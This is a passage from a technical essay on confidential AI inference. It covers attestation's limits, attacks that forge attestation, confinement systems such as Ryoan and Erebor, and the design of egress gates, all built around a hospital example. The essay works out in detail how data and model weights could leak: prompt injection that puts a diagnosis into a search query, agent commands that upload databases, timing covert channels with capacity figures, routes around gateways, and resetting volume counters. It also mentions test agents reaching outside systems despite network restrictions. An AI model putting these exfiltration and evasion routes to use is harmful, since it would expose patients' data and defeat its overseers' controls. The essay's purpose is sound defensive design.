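The CPU has its own version of this procedure, which *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes for Intel TDX. The CVM requests a report from the TDX module, which is Intel's software for managing CVMs, and forwards it to a separate enclave on the host. That enclave signs the report with a key that Intel has certified.

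In Intel's design for machines with NVIDIA GPUs, Intel's service then verifies the CPU evidence, and NVIDIA's service separately verifies the GPU evidence and returns a signed token that other software can check. Somebody still has to establish that both results belong to the same machine, which matters when an attacker can forge one of them.

Key release enforces attestation, because a machine that fails never gets readable weights. It also concentrates trust in whoever runs the key-release authority. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised attestation or key-release administrator as a threat that confidential computing does not protect against. An administrator who can edit the reference values can add their own image to the approved list, and that image will pass every later check. The authority also cannot take a key back. It can refuse the next request, but a CVM that already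 has the key can keep using it or send it to someone else.

The evidence can also be out of date. The random number in step 3 shows that the GPU signed its report recently, but not that anyone measured the software recently. Birkholz and colleagues point out that values may be much older than the signature on them, and that a machine's state can change immediately after it produces evidence. If a CVM has run for three months, a report it signs today can contain hashes from the day it started. Even if the company demanded a new report every hour, those hashes would still match after an intruder took over the inference server in memory.

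### What the two reports cover

A hash changes if even one bit of the measured component changes, so it is excellent evidence of the component's identity, but it doesn't describe what the component does. NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* shows an example reference file with entries named "Measurement_0" and "Measurement_1". A match is evidence that a component is the one NVIDIA approved, and the hospital has to trust NVIDIA about what that component does.

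| | CPU report (Intel TDX) | GPU report |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Processor model | GPU model and a unique identifier |
| Low-level software | Microcode revision and the CVM's firmware | GPU firmware and driver |
| Settings | Those included in the measured startup state | Whether secure boot and debugging are on |
| Operating system | Guest kernel and CVM image | Not covered |
| Inference server | Only if the measured image contains it, or if measured software checks it later | Not covered |
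| Prompts, answers and destinations | Not covered | Not covered |

The CPU column draws on *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026), and the GPU column on NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which specifies the results that NVIDIA's verifier produces. None of the 31 detailed entries in the current version of *GPU Claims* identifies the application running on the GPU. Most cover certificates, signatures, version numbers and whether the hashes match.

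Whether attestation covers the inference server depends on how the company builds its system. Birkholz and colleagues describe a layered arrangement in which each stage measures the next before starting it. The built-in startup code measures the bootloader, and the bootloader measures the operating system. The operating system can measure an application, but only if somebody sets it up to do so. If the chain stops at the operating system and the CVM then downloads its inference server from the internet, the CPU report will be the same whichever server it downloads.

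The cloud provider can also affect what the main measurement covers. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, the basic TDX measurement on Microsoft's Azure covers a layer of Microsoft software beneath the customer's operating system. That layer manages the record of the customer's own software, so a hospital checking an Azure machine would be relying on Microsoft's code for the evidence it cares about most.

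### The argument in four premises

The argument that attestation does not govern egress runs as follows.

1. Attestation identifies the code and settings that the machine loaded.
2. The identity of the code does not settle how it behaves. Approved code may log prompts or contain a flaw.
3. What the code sends depends on inputs that arrive later, and attestation does not measure them.
4. Encryption hides the contents of what the code sends from outside observers.

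So a valid report is compatible with any egress that the loaded code permits.

Let *P* be the loaded code, and let *E(P)* be everything *P* could send out given some sequence of inputs. If the attestation report is true, whatever leaves the machine is in *E(P)*. *E(P)* includes anything an attacker could make *P* send by exploiting a bug, because the exploit is one of the possible inputs. The report rules out only what is outside *E(P)*, so its value for egress control depends entirely on how large *E(P)* is.

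A valid report would be a strong guarantee for a program whose outputs were sufficiently limited. If *P* could only answer "yes" or "no", a hospital asking 10,000 questions a day would receive 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes, and nothing else could leave except through signals such as timing. A language model with tool access can output almost any text, so a valid report would be a much weaker guarantee.

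Attestation identifies the code but doesn't show what it does, which matters most when the hospital has never read it. NVIDIA says the parties don't need unrestricted review of each other's source code before they reach agreement. They can instead agree on signed software, measured builds, permitted network paths and logging rules. For high-assurance deployments, NVIDIA says they may still want a source review or an outside audit. Without one, the hospital would be relying on the company's description of the code when it approved the hash.

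Inputs that arrive after attestation can cause a leak even if the hospital has read every line of the code. Suppose the inference server receives two requests. One asks for a discharge letter, and the model writes it. The other includes a web page with hidden instructions, and the model puts the patient's diagnosis into a search query. The code, the weights and the attestation report are the same in both cases.

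The premise about encryption, unlike the others, concerns whether an outsider can detect a leak. If all traffic were readable, a valid attestation report would still be compatible with anything the code permits, but an outsider could inspect the traffic and notice a leak that attestation had not ruled out. TLS prevents that inspection. Packet sizes and timing still reveal something, as the research on encrypted streaming found, but they are poor evidence of whether an ordinary-looking search query contained a patient's name.

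### Three approved images

Suppose the company's approved image writes every prompt to a log and sends the log to a monitoring firm. The company measured this image and the hospital accepted its hash, so the attestation reports are valid even though every prompt leaks. At 10,000 questions a day and 20 kilobytes per prompt, about 200 megabytes of patient data would leave daily over an encrypted connection. Attestation even makes the leak more dependable, because removing the logging code would change the hash. The hospital is worse off if a setting outside the measured image controls logging, because the reports would be identical whether logging was on or off.

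Attestation is much more useful if the image contains a fixed list of permitted destinations and code that blocks all other connections. A valid report is then good evidence that both were present at startup. The blocking code would stop the compromised server in the earlier example from connecting to an attacker's machine, provided the attacker could not switch the code off. But the list does not restrict what the server sends to permitted destinations, so if the search company is on the list, the query with the diagnosis still goes through.

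The list also has to stay unchanged after startup. Schambach and colleagues warn that an administrator of Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run programs across groups of machines, can open a command line with full privileges inside a CVM. Such an administrator could edit the list without altering the hashes from startup. NVIDIA, however, says its architecture protects against standard administrative tools. Both may be right, because the builder of a guest image can configure it to refuse such commands, and the hospital would need to know whether this image does.

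Attestation provides very little assurance about egress when an agent can run arbitrary commands. In many coding agents, the model writes a command and the surrounding software passes it to the operating system. The attestation report can identify the model, the agent software and the command interpreter, but not the commands, which do not exist yet when the hardware takes its measurements. One of those commands could compress the patient database, split it into pieces and upload it. Here *E(P)* includes nearly everything the CVM can read, sent to any destination it can reach.

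### Measuring the policy itself

A defender of attestation could reply that these examples only show the hospital approving the wrong images. An egress policy is code and configuration, so the company can put it in the measured image, and the hospital can refuse any machine that lacks it. If the company's builds are reproducible, anyone who compiles the published source gets a file with the same hash, so an auditor who reads the source knows what the running program contains. If the company records every approved image in a public log that nobody can edit afterwards, it cannot secretly approve a special image for one hospital. Measurement can also continue at runtime, so that the evidence includes programs that start after the operating system.

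Schambach and colleagues built ENCLAVEX, a system with runtime measurement. It adds a module to the operating system inside the CVM. The module hashes the AI application, signs the result and sends it to a service in a separate enclave, which releases decryption keys only if the hash matches the user's policy. An administrator who opens a command line in the CVM therefore doesn't get the application's keys. The module also disables the functions that copy memory to a file. In tests with an 8-billion-parameter model on an H200 GPU, the researchers found no significant slowdown compared with an ordinary CVM. Two of the researchers work at Scontain, which develops SCONE, the software ENCLAVEX relies on.

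The objection is correct, and it shows that attestation is far more useful than the four premises alone suggest. But the policy code controls what leaves the enclave. If the company removed attestation, the code would still block forbidden connections, although the hospital would have to take the company's word that the code was there. Attestation alone would block nothing, because it only provides evidence that the policy code is present. It does not check whether the policy is a good one.

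A hash identifying a program would also be evidence about its behaviour if somebody had proved mathematically that the program can never send more than a certain amount, or never send to more than one recipient. Such a proof is plausible for a small program that only checks outgoing messages, but much less plausible for a whole inference server with its libraries and operating system.

The measures the objection relies on are also incomplete in today's clouds. According to the Ritual essay, Google signs and publishes the firmware for its confidential machines, but not the source code, and outsiders cannot reproduce the build. Microsoft has published the source of its layer on Azure, but offers no way to confirm that the running version came from it. The essay also describes research in which the host passed the guest operating system a hardware description containing executable code, which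 the guest ran with access to its private memory. Google does not publish signed reference values for these descriptions, according to the essay, so a customer has nothing to compare them with. If that is still true, a hospital could verify every part of the company's image and miss code that came from the host.

Runtime measurement has a further limit for the agent. The operating system could hash every command before running it, but the model composes new commands for each task, so there is no list of approved hashes to compare them with. The record would help someone investigate a leak, but preventing one would require software that judges each command, or what it sends, as it happens.

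### Who is responsible for egress

NVIDIA's 2026 reference architecture treats egress as a separate task from attestation. As data owner, the hospital sets the rules for egress, who may call the service, and what the company may keep. The model owner sets the conditions for releasing the model key.

However, writing a policy and carrying it out are separate responsibilities. NVIDIA makes the application developer responsible for handling prompts and controlling authorisation and retention, and the developer is supposed to follow the data owner's policy. In the hospital case, the developer would be the company. In NVIDIA's version for Kubernetes, requests also pass through the network rules of the cluster, which the cloud provider runs.

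The hospital therefore depends on two other parties to enforce its egress policy. The company writes the code that might leak, and the provider is the party that confidential computing is designed to exclude. This arrangement can still be useful, because a provider that honestly enforces the network rules will contain a compromised inference server, and a well-behaved server needs little containment. But if both parties fail, or if they cooperate against the hospital, the attestation report may remain valid.

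### When the evidence is false

Everything so far assumes that a valid report is true. Birkholz and colleagues warn that anyone who compromises the attestation keys can forge evidence. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, disclosed in October 2025, that extracted such keys from current Intel servers with "UpToDate" status, meaning that they were fully trusted. The attack requires physical access to the server. The equipment cost under $1,000, compared with about $170,000 in earlier work, and the researchers consider the attack within reach of hobbyists.

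Anyone with an extracted key could sign reports containing any measurements they chose, even on an unprotected machine. According to the Ritual piece, one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest level of trust.

The researchers also ran two GPU applications, a programming notebook and a front end for a language model, outside any TEE while passing NVIDIA's attestation. They presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own, so they didn't have to extract a key from a GPU. NVIDIA's list of claims has no entry for the CVM that a GPU is serving. The software that connects the two normally runs inside the CVM, so if the CVM is fake, the attacker controls that software.

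A dishonest employee of the cloud provider who had obtained a key could present valid reports for an unprotected server. The company would then send the key to its weights, the hospital would send its records, and the employee could read both. Any egress policy code in the approved image would have no effect, because that image would not be running.

AMD's processors are affected too. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from software inside a CVM on AMD's Zen 5 generation, which has a newer defence against earlier attacks of this kind. They also took an application's private key directly from an Intel enclave, so better protecting only the attestation keys would not solve the problem. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the disclosure came weeks after those of two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, which worked on an older generation of Intel servers.

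Intel replied that such attacks are out of scope. Its 28 October announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as affected, and says the research does not change the company's earlier position on physical attacks. AMD took the same view and, according to the Ritual author, plans no firmware update. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it cannot fix the memory encryption in current processors with a microcode update, so they expect the attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

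Intel's position is consistent with its own threat model, but that model is narrower than the Confidential Computing Consortium's, which covers basic physical attacks. Some designers still expect that protection. Schambach and colleagues assume an attacker who can physically probe memory, yet their ENCLAVEX design relies on Intel TDX to establish that the CVM is genuine. The TEE.fail results indicate that TDX cannot establish this against such an attacker.

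The main change since the disclosure has been an effort to prove where a server is. An ordinary attestation report doesn't include location. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach compare two schemes for adding it.

| | Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement | Flashbots' Data Center Execution Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| How it works | The cloud provider signs a statement that a particular processor is in its inventory, and the verifier matches this to an identifier in the CPU report | The CVM's report is tied to a second report from a security chip that the infrastructure owner certifies |
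| Does it check the hypervisor? | No | Yes |
| Main drawback | The host's software could still be malicious | Harder to integrate |

Both authors are affiliated with Flashbots, which developed one of the schemes, though they acknowledge that Intel's simpler one may be enough for conventional clouds. They also point out that, under either scheme, someone at the data centre could remove an approved server from the building and it would still pass until its endorsement expired or the provider updated its inventory.

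Adoption was incomplete when the Ritual essay was written. Intel's scheme was optional and its tools had not shipped. Google's confidential machines carried no signature from Google as the operator, so someone could run Google's published firmware on a home computer and get a report that appeared to come from a Google data centre. Azure did have an operator's signature. The essay mentions work at Google on a way to tie reports to its own machines, so Google's position may have changed.

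These schemes protect the hospital against a stranger who runs a forged enclave in a basement. They protect it much less against the cloud provider, because the provider signs the statement and has physical access to the server. Guards and access controls make a secret attack inside a large data centre difficult, and the Ritual author considers it reasonable to rely on them for most purposes. The hospital must then still trust the provider's handling of the hardware, but not its software or remote administrators. A hospital that doesn't want to trust the provider even with the hardware could put the servers in its own building. Birkholz and colleagues describe a suitable arrangement, in which the verifier accepts only individually listed devices rather than every genuine device from a manufacturer.

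## Confinement: keeping a program from passing on what it reads

An enclave's hardware provides isolation, which stops outsiders from reading what is inside. To keep patients' records inside, the hospital also needs confinement, which stops a program from passing the data it handles to anyone unauthorised.

Either property can hold without the other. The approved image that logged every prompt to a monitoring firm was isolated, because no administrator could read its memory, but it was not confined, because it sent the prompts to the firm. Suppose the company instead rents an ordinary server without memory encryption, on a network that lets it contact only the hospital. Leaving subtler leaks aside, this server is confined because it cannot send the records to anyone else. The cloud provider's administrator can still read them in its memory, so it is not isolated.

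### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) described this problem before enclaves existed. A customer gives confidential data to a program that somebody else owns, which Lampson called a service. The service can harm the customer by doing its job badly or by leaking the data to the service's owner. Bad work produces wrong outputs that the customer may notice, but a leak generally leaves no sign. Here the hospital is the customer and the company's inference server is the service.

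Lampson wanted to confine any program, so that the customer wouldn't have to understand its code. A confined program might stop working, but it must not be able to leak. He sorted leaks into three kinds.

| Kind of channel | One of Lampson's examples | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Storage: places the service can write to and an outside program can read | A temporary file that the owner reads before the service deletes it | A log, or a cache that keeps text between requests |
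| Legitimate: outputs the service is supposed to produce | The bill | An answer, a tool call, or the token count on an invoice |
| Covert: effects that nobody intended as communication | Changes in how heavily the service uses the machine | The pauses between tokens, or bursts of GPU activity |

Leaking data through a bill is a more serious problem now than it was in 1973. Lampson thought a restricted format could limit the leak to a few bits or tens of bits per bill. AI companies often charge by the token, and if a model can choose any length from 1 to 4,096 tokens, an itemised bill can carry 12 bits for every answer.

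Some storage channels are hard to recognise as storage. On a system that prevents one program from writing a file while another reads it, a service that can only read files can still send data. The service opens a file to signal a 1 or leaves it closed to signal a 0, and a program run by the service's owner reads the bit by trying to open the same file for writing. Two more files signal when a bit is ready and when the receiver has read it.

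Writers now usually count hidden storage channels as covert too. *IOValve* (Lee, Drean and colleagues, 2025) uses "covert storage channel" for secrets placed in unused fields of a network packet.

Lampson's simplest solution was to require that a program keep no memory between calls and never call another program. He considered this impractical, because even an innocent-looking request to the operating system can leak information. He therefore allowed the program to call other programs if they were either confined too or trusted not to help it leak. The operating system has to be trusted and has to block every channel it creates.

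For legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposed letting the customer determine everything the service puts into them. The hospital would agree to the bill in advance and specify the timing, and the operating system would slow the program down or generate fake disk activity to match. Lampson admitted that this could add a lot of overhead. He suggested an alternative with less overhead, which was to accept some leakage and limit how much information the covert channels could carry.

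### Noninterference and authorised release

In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave the strictest form of confinement a mathematical definition. Under their property, noninterference, what one group of users does has no effect on what another group sees. For a deterministic program, let *s* be the secret inputs, *p* the other inputs, and *O(s, p)* everything a particular observer can see. Noninterference holds if

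*O(s, p) = O(s′, p)* for every *s*, *s′* and *p*.

The formula means that changing the secret never changes what the observer sees. If the hospital swapped one patient's record for another's, a cloud provider watching the network would see packets of the same sizes at the same times. The ciphertext would differ, but it looks random to anyone without the key. A program may satisfy the formula when *O* contains only text but fail it when *O* also contains response times.

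Whether the company's service can satisfy noninterference depends on the observer and the secret.

| Observer | Secret | Can noninterference hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Patients' records | In principle, if packets have one size and leave on a fixed schedule |
| Another hospital | Patients' records | In principle, if the two hospitals' requests cannot affect each other's answers or timing |
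| Search company | Patients' records | Only if searches never depend on a record |
| Doctor | Model weights | No, because the answers depend on the weights |

A useful AI service cannot keep its answers independent of every secret for every observer. To help a doctor, its answers have to depend on both the company's weights and the patient's record. Somebody therefore has to authorise the release of some secret information, which is known as declassification. The hospital might allow answers about a patient to go to that patient's doctor, and the company might accept that each answer reveals a little about its weights.

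A declassification rule needs to specify who may release which data, and to whom. A rule as broad as "the doctor may see whatever the model writes" also permits the release of any information hidden in the text.

### How much a channel can carry

A channel's capacity is the highest rate, in bits per second, at which a sender can get information through it with as few errors as the sender likes. If the sender transmits *r* signals per second and each is one of *k* signals that the receiver can always tell apart, the capacity is

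*C = r* log₂ *k*.

Suppose an attacker has taken over the inference server and is working with someone at the cloud provider. The server can finish each answer at one of eight times that the accomplice can tell apart, so each answer carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits. At 10,000 questions a day, the server sends an answer every 8.64 seconds on average, which gives a capacity of 3 ÷ 8.64, or about 0.35 bits per second. At that rate, leaking the 256-bit key to the weights would take 86 answers, or about 12 minutes, while leaking a terabyte of weights would take about 730,000 years.

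Noise reduces the capacity. If the server used only two finishing times and the accomplice misread one answer in ten, each answer would carry 1 − *H*(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits, where *H(e)* = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂ (1 − *e*) measures the uncertainty caused by an error rate of *e*. Sending the key would then take at least about 480 answers, or a little over an hour. Lampson had already noted that, with a suitable code, any nonzero effect on the system, however small, can carry information reliably.

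Engineers usually limit covert channels instead of eliminating them, partly because nobody knows how to find them all. Lampson doubted there would ever be a rigorous way to list every channel in even a moderately complex system. Fixing bugs doesn't remove these channels because, according to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, they are typically a side effect of trusted software working properly.

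Almost any shared resource can carry a signal. Lee and colleagues ran a program that saturated a server's memory while the server's network card handled someone else's traffic. The program sent no packets of its own, but the average network delay rose from 6.06 to 8.75 microseconds, and the measurements with and without the program did not overlap. Such a program could saturate the memory at chosen moments to send data to anyone timing the traffic.

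Eliminating the leak through finishing times would also slow most answers, because the company would have to make every answer take as long as the slowest one. If the slowest took a minute, the doctor would wait a minute for "yes". Allowing eight standard durations would make most answers much faster, but would leak up to three bits per answer.

### Ryoan

*Ryoan* (Hunt, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) applied enclaves to Lampson's problem. In one example, a genetics company analyses a user's health data and sends part of the work to Amazon's machine-learning service. The user trusts neither company with the data, and the companies don't trust each other with their trade secrets. Either company's software may leak the data to a colluding machine owner, for example by encoding it in a sequence of system calls (requests to the operating system). Everyone has to trust Ryoan and Intel's SGX.

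Ryoan runs each company's program, or module, in a sandbox inside an enclave.

1. The user approves a chain of modules through which data flows in one direction, without loops.
2. Each module starts up with access to files and the network, so that it can load what it needs.
3. When the user's data arrives, the sandbox cuts off the module's access to the operating system. From then on, the module has only its own memory and temporary files held in memory.
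4. The module processes the data once, and the sandbox passes the output to the next module or back to the user.
5. The sandbox deletes the module or restores it to the state it was in before it saw the data.

Restoring a saved state matters for speed, because in the tests a virus scanner took 24 seconds to load its database but only about an eighth of a second to scan an email.

Ryoan controls what data can be released by labeling it with the parties whose secrets it may contain. A module takes on the labels of everything it reads and passes them to its output. A company's module can remove only that company's label. Ryoan removes the user's label only when it sends the result to the user over an authenticated connection. The AI company's code could therefore release the company's own secrets but not the hospital's.

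Ryoan requires output size to be a fixed function of input size, set before the data arrives. It pads shorter outputs and truncates longer ones. For example, a spam filter's output is the length of the email plus room for a score. For a language model, the company would have to choose a maximum answer length, and every answer would take up that much space.

Timing is harder to control because the module determines when it finishes. Fixing the processing time in advance would close the channel, but Hunt and colleagues left this for future work. Their other option is to round the time up to one of a few preset durations. With eight durations, a module can leak three bits per request, as in the example above.

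A module that sees each input only once can't leak more of it on a second attempt, but this protection fails if the user sends the same data again. Hunt and colleagues warn that a module with access to random numbers could leak a different bit each time and eventually reveal the whole input. The hospital would be exposed because a doctor who asks several questions about a patient sends much of the same record each time, and language models commonly use random numbers to choose their words. Even without random numbers, a malicious module could use the wording of each question to decide which bit to leak.

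The slowdown compared with running the same programs normally was 27% for image recognition, 48% for email filtering, 91% for translation and 419% for health analysis. The health program did so little computation per request that most of its running time went to handling the data. Hunt and colleagues measured this on a laptop with the first SGX processor they could buy. They estimated some of the SGX overhead by inserting delays, so the figures are approximate.

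The main unsolved problem is that a module can signal to the host through the hardware, using processor caches, memory access patterns or performance counters. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that each of these can defeat Ryoan, and they leave the fixes to hardware designers.

### Erebor

Nine years later, Zhang, Priolkar and colleagues (2025), in *Erebor*, built a similar sandbox for whole CVMs, using Intel TDX. In their threat model, the service provider returns correct results but secretly collects its clients' data, and the cloud provider may help. Between them they control the service program, the CVM's operating system and the hypervisor. Data could leak in three ways:

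- The operating system reads the program's memory.
- The program writes the data to a disk or sends it over the network.
- The program encodes the data in the details or frequency of its system calls.

Zhang and colleagues point out that Veil and NestedSGX, two earlier systems for building enclaves inside a CVM, block only the operating system's access to the data. Both systems trust the program in the enclave, so that program can leak the data.

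Erebor adds a small security monitor to the operating system's kernel, the core that normally has full control of the machine. The monitor loads before the rest of the kernel and scans it for instructions that could bypass the monitor's controls. If it finds any, the kernel doesn't start. The kernel then has to go through the monitor to change how memory is mapped or communicate with the hypervisor.

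The hospital would use attestation to check the firmware and the monitor, then send its data over an encrypted channel that ends in the monitor. The monitor puts the data in a sandbox with the company's program. With a few exceptions, such as the call for exchanging data with the client, the monitor kills the program if it then tries to make a system call or contact the hypervisor. The hospital therefore doesn't have to read the inference server's code to know where the server's output can go.

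Zhang and colleagues had to change only a few dozen lines to adapt llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models. They removed the code that printed each token and the code that wrote the answer to a log file, and added a call that passes the finished answer to the monitor. This prevents leaks through the log file, but the doctor would have to wait for the whole answer.

The monitor pads the output to a fixed length, but the prototype does not address leaks through timing. Zhang and colleagues suggest releasing outputs at fixed intervals or using preset durations, as in Ryoan. The sandbox also shares processor caches with the untrusted kernel. They say an efficient, provable defence against leaks through such shared hardware would require changing the hardware.

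Across five programs, Erebor added 4.5 to 13.2% to the running time, with a geometric mean of 8.1%. The program it slowed the most was llama.cpp, running a 7-billion-parameter model on the CPU. Programs also took 11.5 to 52.7% longer to start, though a provider can start them in advance. Several sandboxes can share one read-only copy of a model, which reduced the memory used by eight sandboxes from about 36 to 8 gigabytes.

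These results come from an incomplete prototype. It exchanged data with the client through a debugging interface instead of the network, and it lacked one of the hardware checks that protect the monitor because Linux did not yet support that check. Zhang and colleagues expect the check to add little overhead.

Erebor also protects only the client's data. If the hospital sent a crafted prompt that made the inference server output part of its weights, the monitor would deliver them. The sandbox cannot open network connections, so the model could not search the web for a drug interaction.

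### Confinement with GPUs

Neither Ryoan nor Erebor supports GPUs. Lee and colleagues name two newer systems, DLBox and ContinuumAI, that give a sandbox access to a GPU, but they argue that sandboxes inside CVMs still leak through shared processor hardware.

Edgeless Systems, a confidential-computing company, says in its own documentation that its inference code runs in a sandbox inside the confidential environment and can communicate only with the GPU and an encryption proxy, not directly with the disk or the network. *Rethinking the confidential cloud through a unified low-level abstraction for composable isolation* (2025) uses a similar arrangement, with an enclave and a sandbox inside one CVM, as an example of how its system, Tyche, could keep prompts from leaking.

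IOValve, which Lee and colleagues built, deals with timing most directly. The customer rents whole servers with GPUs, and all network traffic passes through a programmable network device with its own processor and memory. The device collects data from the server and sends encrypted packets of one size at fixed intervals to destinations the customer has approved. It sends dummy packets when it has no data to send, so an observer sees the same traffic whatever the server's software does.

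When Lee and colleagues repeated the memory-saturation test with the traffic held in the device's own memory, the delay rose only from 7.04 to 7.09 microseconds. With IOValve, fine-tuning Llama 3 models took 2.1 to 4.1% longer, and the highest rate of token generation for batches of prompts fell by 1.4%. The researchers used two servers, each with one Tesla P40, an older GPU without confidential mode.

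IOValve assumes a different adversary from confidential computing. Its customers distrust all the cloud provider's software but trust the provider's hardware and physical security. Lee and colleagues argue that a large provider has too much to lose by cheating its customers and that few of its employees can get near the machines. They also say the design is less suitable for chatbots, whose unpredictable message lengths would require large, mostly empty packets. The hospital could more easily use IOValve to summarise a day's records overnight.

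### The reference monitor

All these systems put a small trusted component between an untrusted program and the outside world. James Anderson described the general idea, the reference monitor, in a 1972 report for the US Air Force. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to access data or other resources, and it must meet three requirements.

- **Always invoked.** The program has no way around the monitor. Checking the inference server's web traffic doesn't protect the hospital if the server can write the same text to an unchecked log.
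- **Tamper-proof.** The program cannot alter the monitor or switch it off.
- **Small enough to verify.** People can analyse and test the monitor thoroughly enough to be confident that it is correct.

Erebor's design comes fairly close. Its monitor intercepts every exit that the program's software can trigger, and the kernel cannot write to the monitor's memory. The monitor has fewer than 5,000 lines of code, compared with 57,000 in the kernel of Gramine-TDX, a small operating system that Zhang and colleagues considered as an alternative. But the monitor is small partly because it checks only an answer's destination and length. Judging the answer's content would take far more code.

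## What an egress gate needs and where it can stand

An egress gate is a reference monitor for data leaving the enclave. Every permitted outbound flow passes through it, and it can block, limit or inspect each one. Anderson's requirements test whether anyone can rely on such a component. An AI service also needs rules for what the gate does with an answer, a search query or a log entry. The ways the hospital's records could leak suggest six rules: one exit, refusal by default, named destinations, volume limits, blocking on failure, and a log that does not itself leak data.

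### Six requirements

The gate has to be the only way out. In the hospital case, the company has to route logs, telemetry, crash dumps and remote debugging sessions through the gate, as it does the answers, or switch them off. In *Beyond Attestation*, a proposal for controlling what AI systems release about their models, Das (2026) asks operators to list every path out of the protected area and argue that each one is closed or controlled. The list has to include memory that the host can read, direct transfers between devices, and diagnostic interfaces. Network restrictions do not always hold, and AI laboratories reported in 2026 that agents under test had reached outside systems despite them.

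The gate should refuse anything that no rule permits. Suppose an update to the inference server includes a library that reports usage statistics to its maker. If the gate blocked only forbidden destinations, the reports would get through, because nobody knew to forbid that address. A list of permitted destinations would block them, and the company would learn about the library from the gate's records. The gate should also permit only listed kinds of message, so if the model gains a new tool, its calls are refused until somebody writes a rule permitting them, which will annoy developers.

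Rules should identify each destination by something the host cannot redirect. The host carries the packets and can deliver them to a machine other than the one at the intended internet address, so the gate should make the other end prove that it holds a particular cryptographic key. Das treats a destination as a security domain, which a rule might identify by a public key, a customer account or an attested machine. A web address can be too broad, because thousands of customers of a cloud storage service may share one. A rule that lets the company save files there also lets an intruder save them to a different account, unless the gate checks the account too. The rules also have to match data to destinations, so that the search company may receive search queries but not a discharge letter.

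Limits on volume can catch leaks that content checks miss. The gate counts how much data each customer, tool and destination has received, and stops sending at a limit the company sets from normal traffic. The count is hard to protect because the host can restart the gate or restore an old copy of its disk. Suppose the gate allows one gigabyte a day and keeps its count in memory, so that every restart resets it to zero. Leaking a terabyte of weights would take 1,000 days without restarts. If restarting the gate and sending the next gigabyte takes a minute, a host working with a compromised inference server could leak the weights in about 17 hours.

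The count therefore has to be stored where the host cannot roll it back, such as in a hardware counter that only goes up or a service that the hospital runs. If several gates share a limit, two could also use the same last gigabyte at the same time. Das suggests giving each gate its own portion of the limit.

When the gate crashes, or cannot reach the service that holds its counts, it should fail closed, meaning that nothing leaves. In a hospital, a doctor with a patient waiting would then get no answer. The staff need a way to work without the model until the gate is back, because an emergency switch that bypasses the gate would be another exit. Das wants a failure to block only the messages that depend on whatever failed, so that a damaged count for one hospital doesn't stop the others. A crash halfway through a release is awkward because the gate may have deducted a message from the hospital's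 allowance but have no record of whether the message left. Restoring the allowance could let the same amount leave twice, but never restoring it would gradually use up the allowance on messages that nobody received.

The gate's record of what it let out can also leak information. Recording the time, destination, size and rule is enough for many investigations. Adding a hash of each message would let an investigator check later whether a particular text had left, but a plain hash reveals short messages. If an answer is one of 500 diagnoses, anyone with the record can hash all 500 and see which one matches. A hash that also depends on a secret key prevents this. Even an exact count can reveal how busy a customer is, so Das suggests that outsiders might learn only whether the count is acceptable. Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers are designed without general-purpose logging and can send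 out only log entries in formats fixed in advance.

### Four positions

Where the gate stands largely determines whether the inference server can tamper with it and how much code people have to verify. The table compares four positions from the hospital's point of view.

| Position | What it can see | Whom the hospital has to trust | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter inside the CVM | The text of each message, and the prompt and user behind it | The company's filter, the guest operating system and the processor's maker | An intruder who controls the guest operating system, or an exit that the filter does not cover |
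| Separate attested gateway | The text of whatever reaches it, with its destination, size and timing | The gateway's software, whoever approves that software, and the processor's maker | A route around the gateway, data hidden in innocent-looking text, or a forged attestation report |
| Host or network device | Addresses, sizes and timing | The cloud provider | A provider that cooperates with the attacker, or data sent over a permitted connection |
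| Physical link | The amount of traffic | Whoever installs and guards the link | A second link, a removed disk, or a leak slow enough to fit |

A filter can inspect more from inside the CVM than from anywhere else. It can detect that a search query came from a prompt containing a patient's record, and it can cover exits that bypass a network gateway, such as the virtual console and the disk.

The filter's weakness is that it shares a machine with other software. If the filter is a library within the inference server, whoever takes over the server can skip it. If the filter is a separate program, the guest operating system keeps the two apart, but not reliably. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) warns that a kernel exploit or a wrong security setting can let one workload in a CVM read another's memory. A monitor that controls the kernel, as in Erebor, removes this weakness, but it can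 stay small only if it does little content checking.

A separate gateway runs in its own CVM, so an attacker who takes over the inference server and its operating system doesn't control the gate. The gateway can be a small machine without a GPU unless it uses a large model to check content. Giving each workload its own CVM typically takes a few hundred megabytes of memory, according to Asad and colleagues, which is very little compared with what the inference server uses.

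The gateway can only check what reaches it, though, and the host carries the packets between the two CVMs. If a compromised server addresses its packets directly to the attacker and the host delivers them, they bypass the gateway. Tool calls can also go unchecked if the inference server sets up its own TLS connection to the search company through the gateway, because the gateway then receives only ciphertext. To prevent this, the server has to send the query in a form the gateway can read, and the gateway has to open the connection to the search company itself.

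### Stopping traffic without reading it

The cloud provider can stop a packet without reading it. It can block destinations with a firewall, slow a connection, or cut it off after a set amount of data. Since the provider can already cut off the workload's network entirely, asking it to enforce a limit gives it no new power.

But a hospital that distrusts the provider cannot count on it to use this power, since a provider that wanted the records could let them pass. The hospital would have to take the provider's word that the firewall was on, because the attestation reports describe only the CVM and the GPU and would be the same either way.

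The firewall is still worth having against everyone else, because an outsider who takes over the inference server would also have to corrupt the provider. The company, unlike the hospital, may worry mainly about remote thieves stealing its weights, in which case it can reasonably treat the provider's firewall as a main defence.

The company could connect its servers to the outside world through a physical link whose maximum bit rate no software can raise. Even an attacker who had taken over every computer in the building could not make it carry more. But the link limits only the rate, so stolen weights could still leave in place of answers, and a 32-byte key would pass through even a very slow link almost at once.

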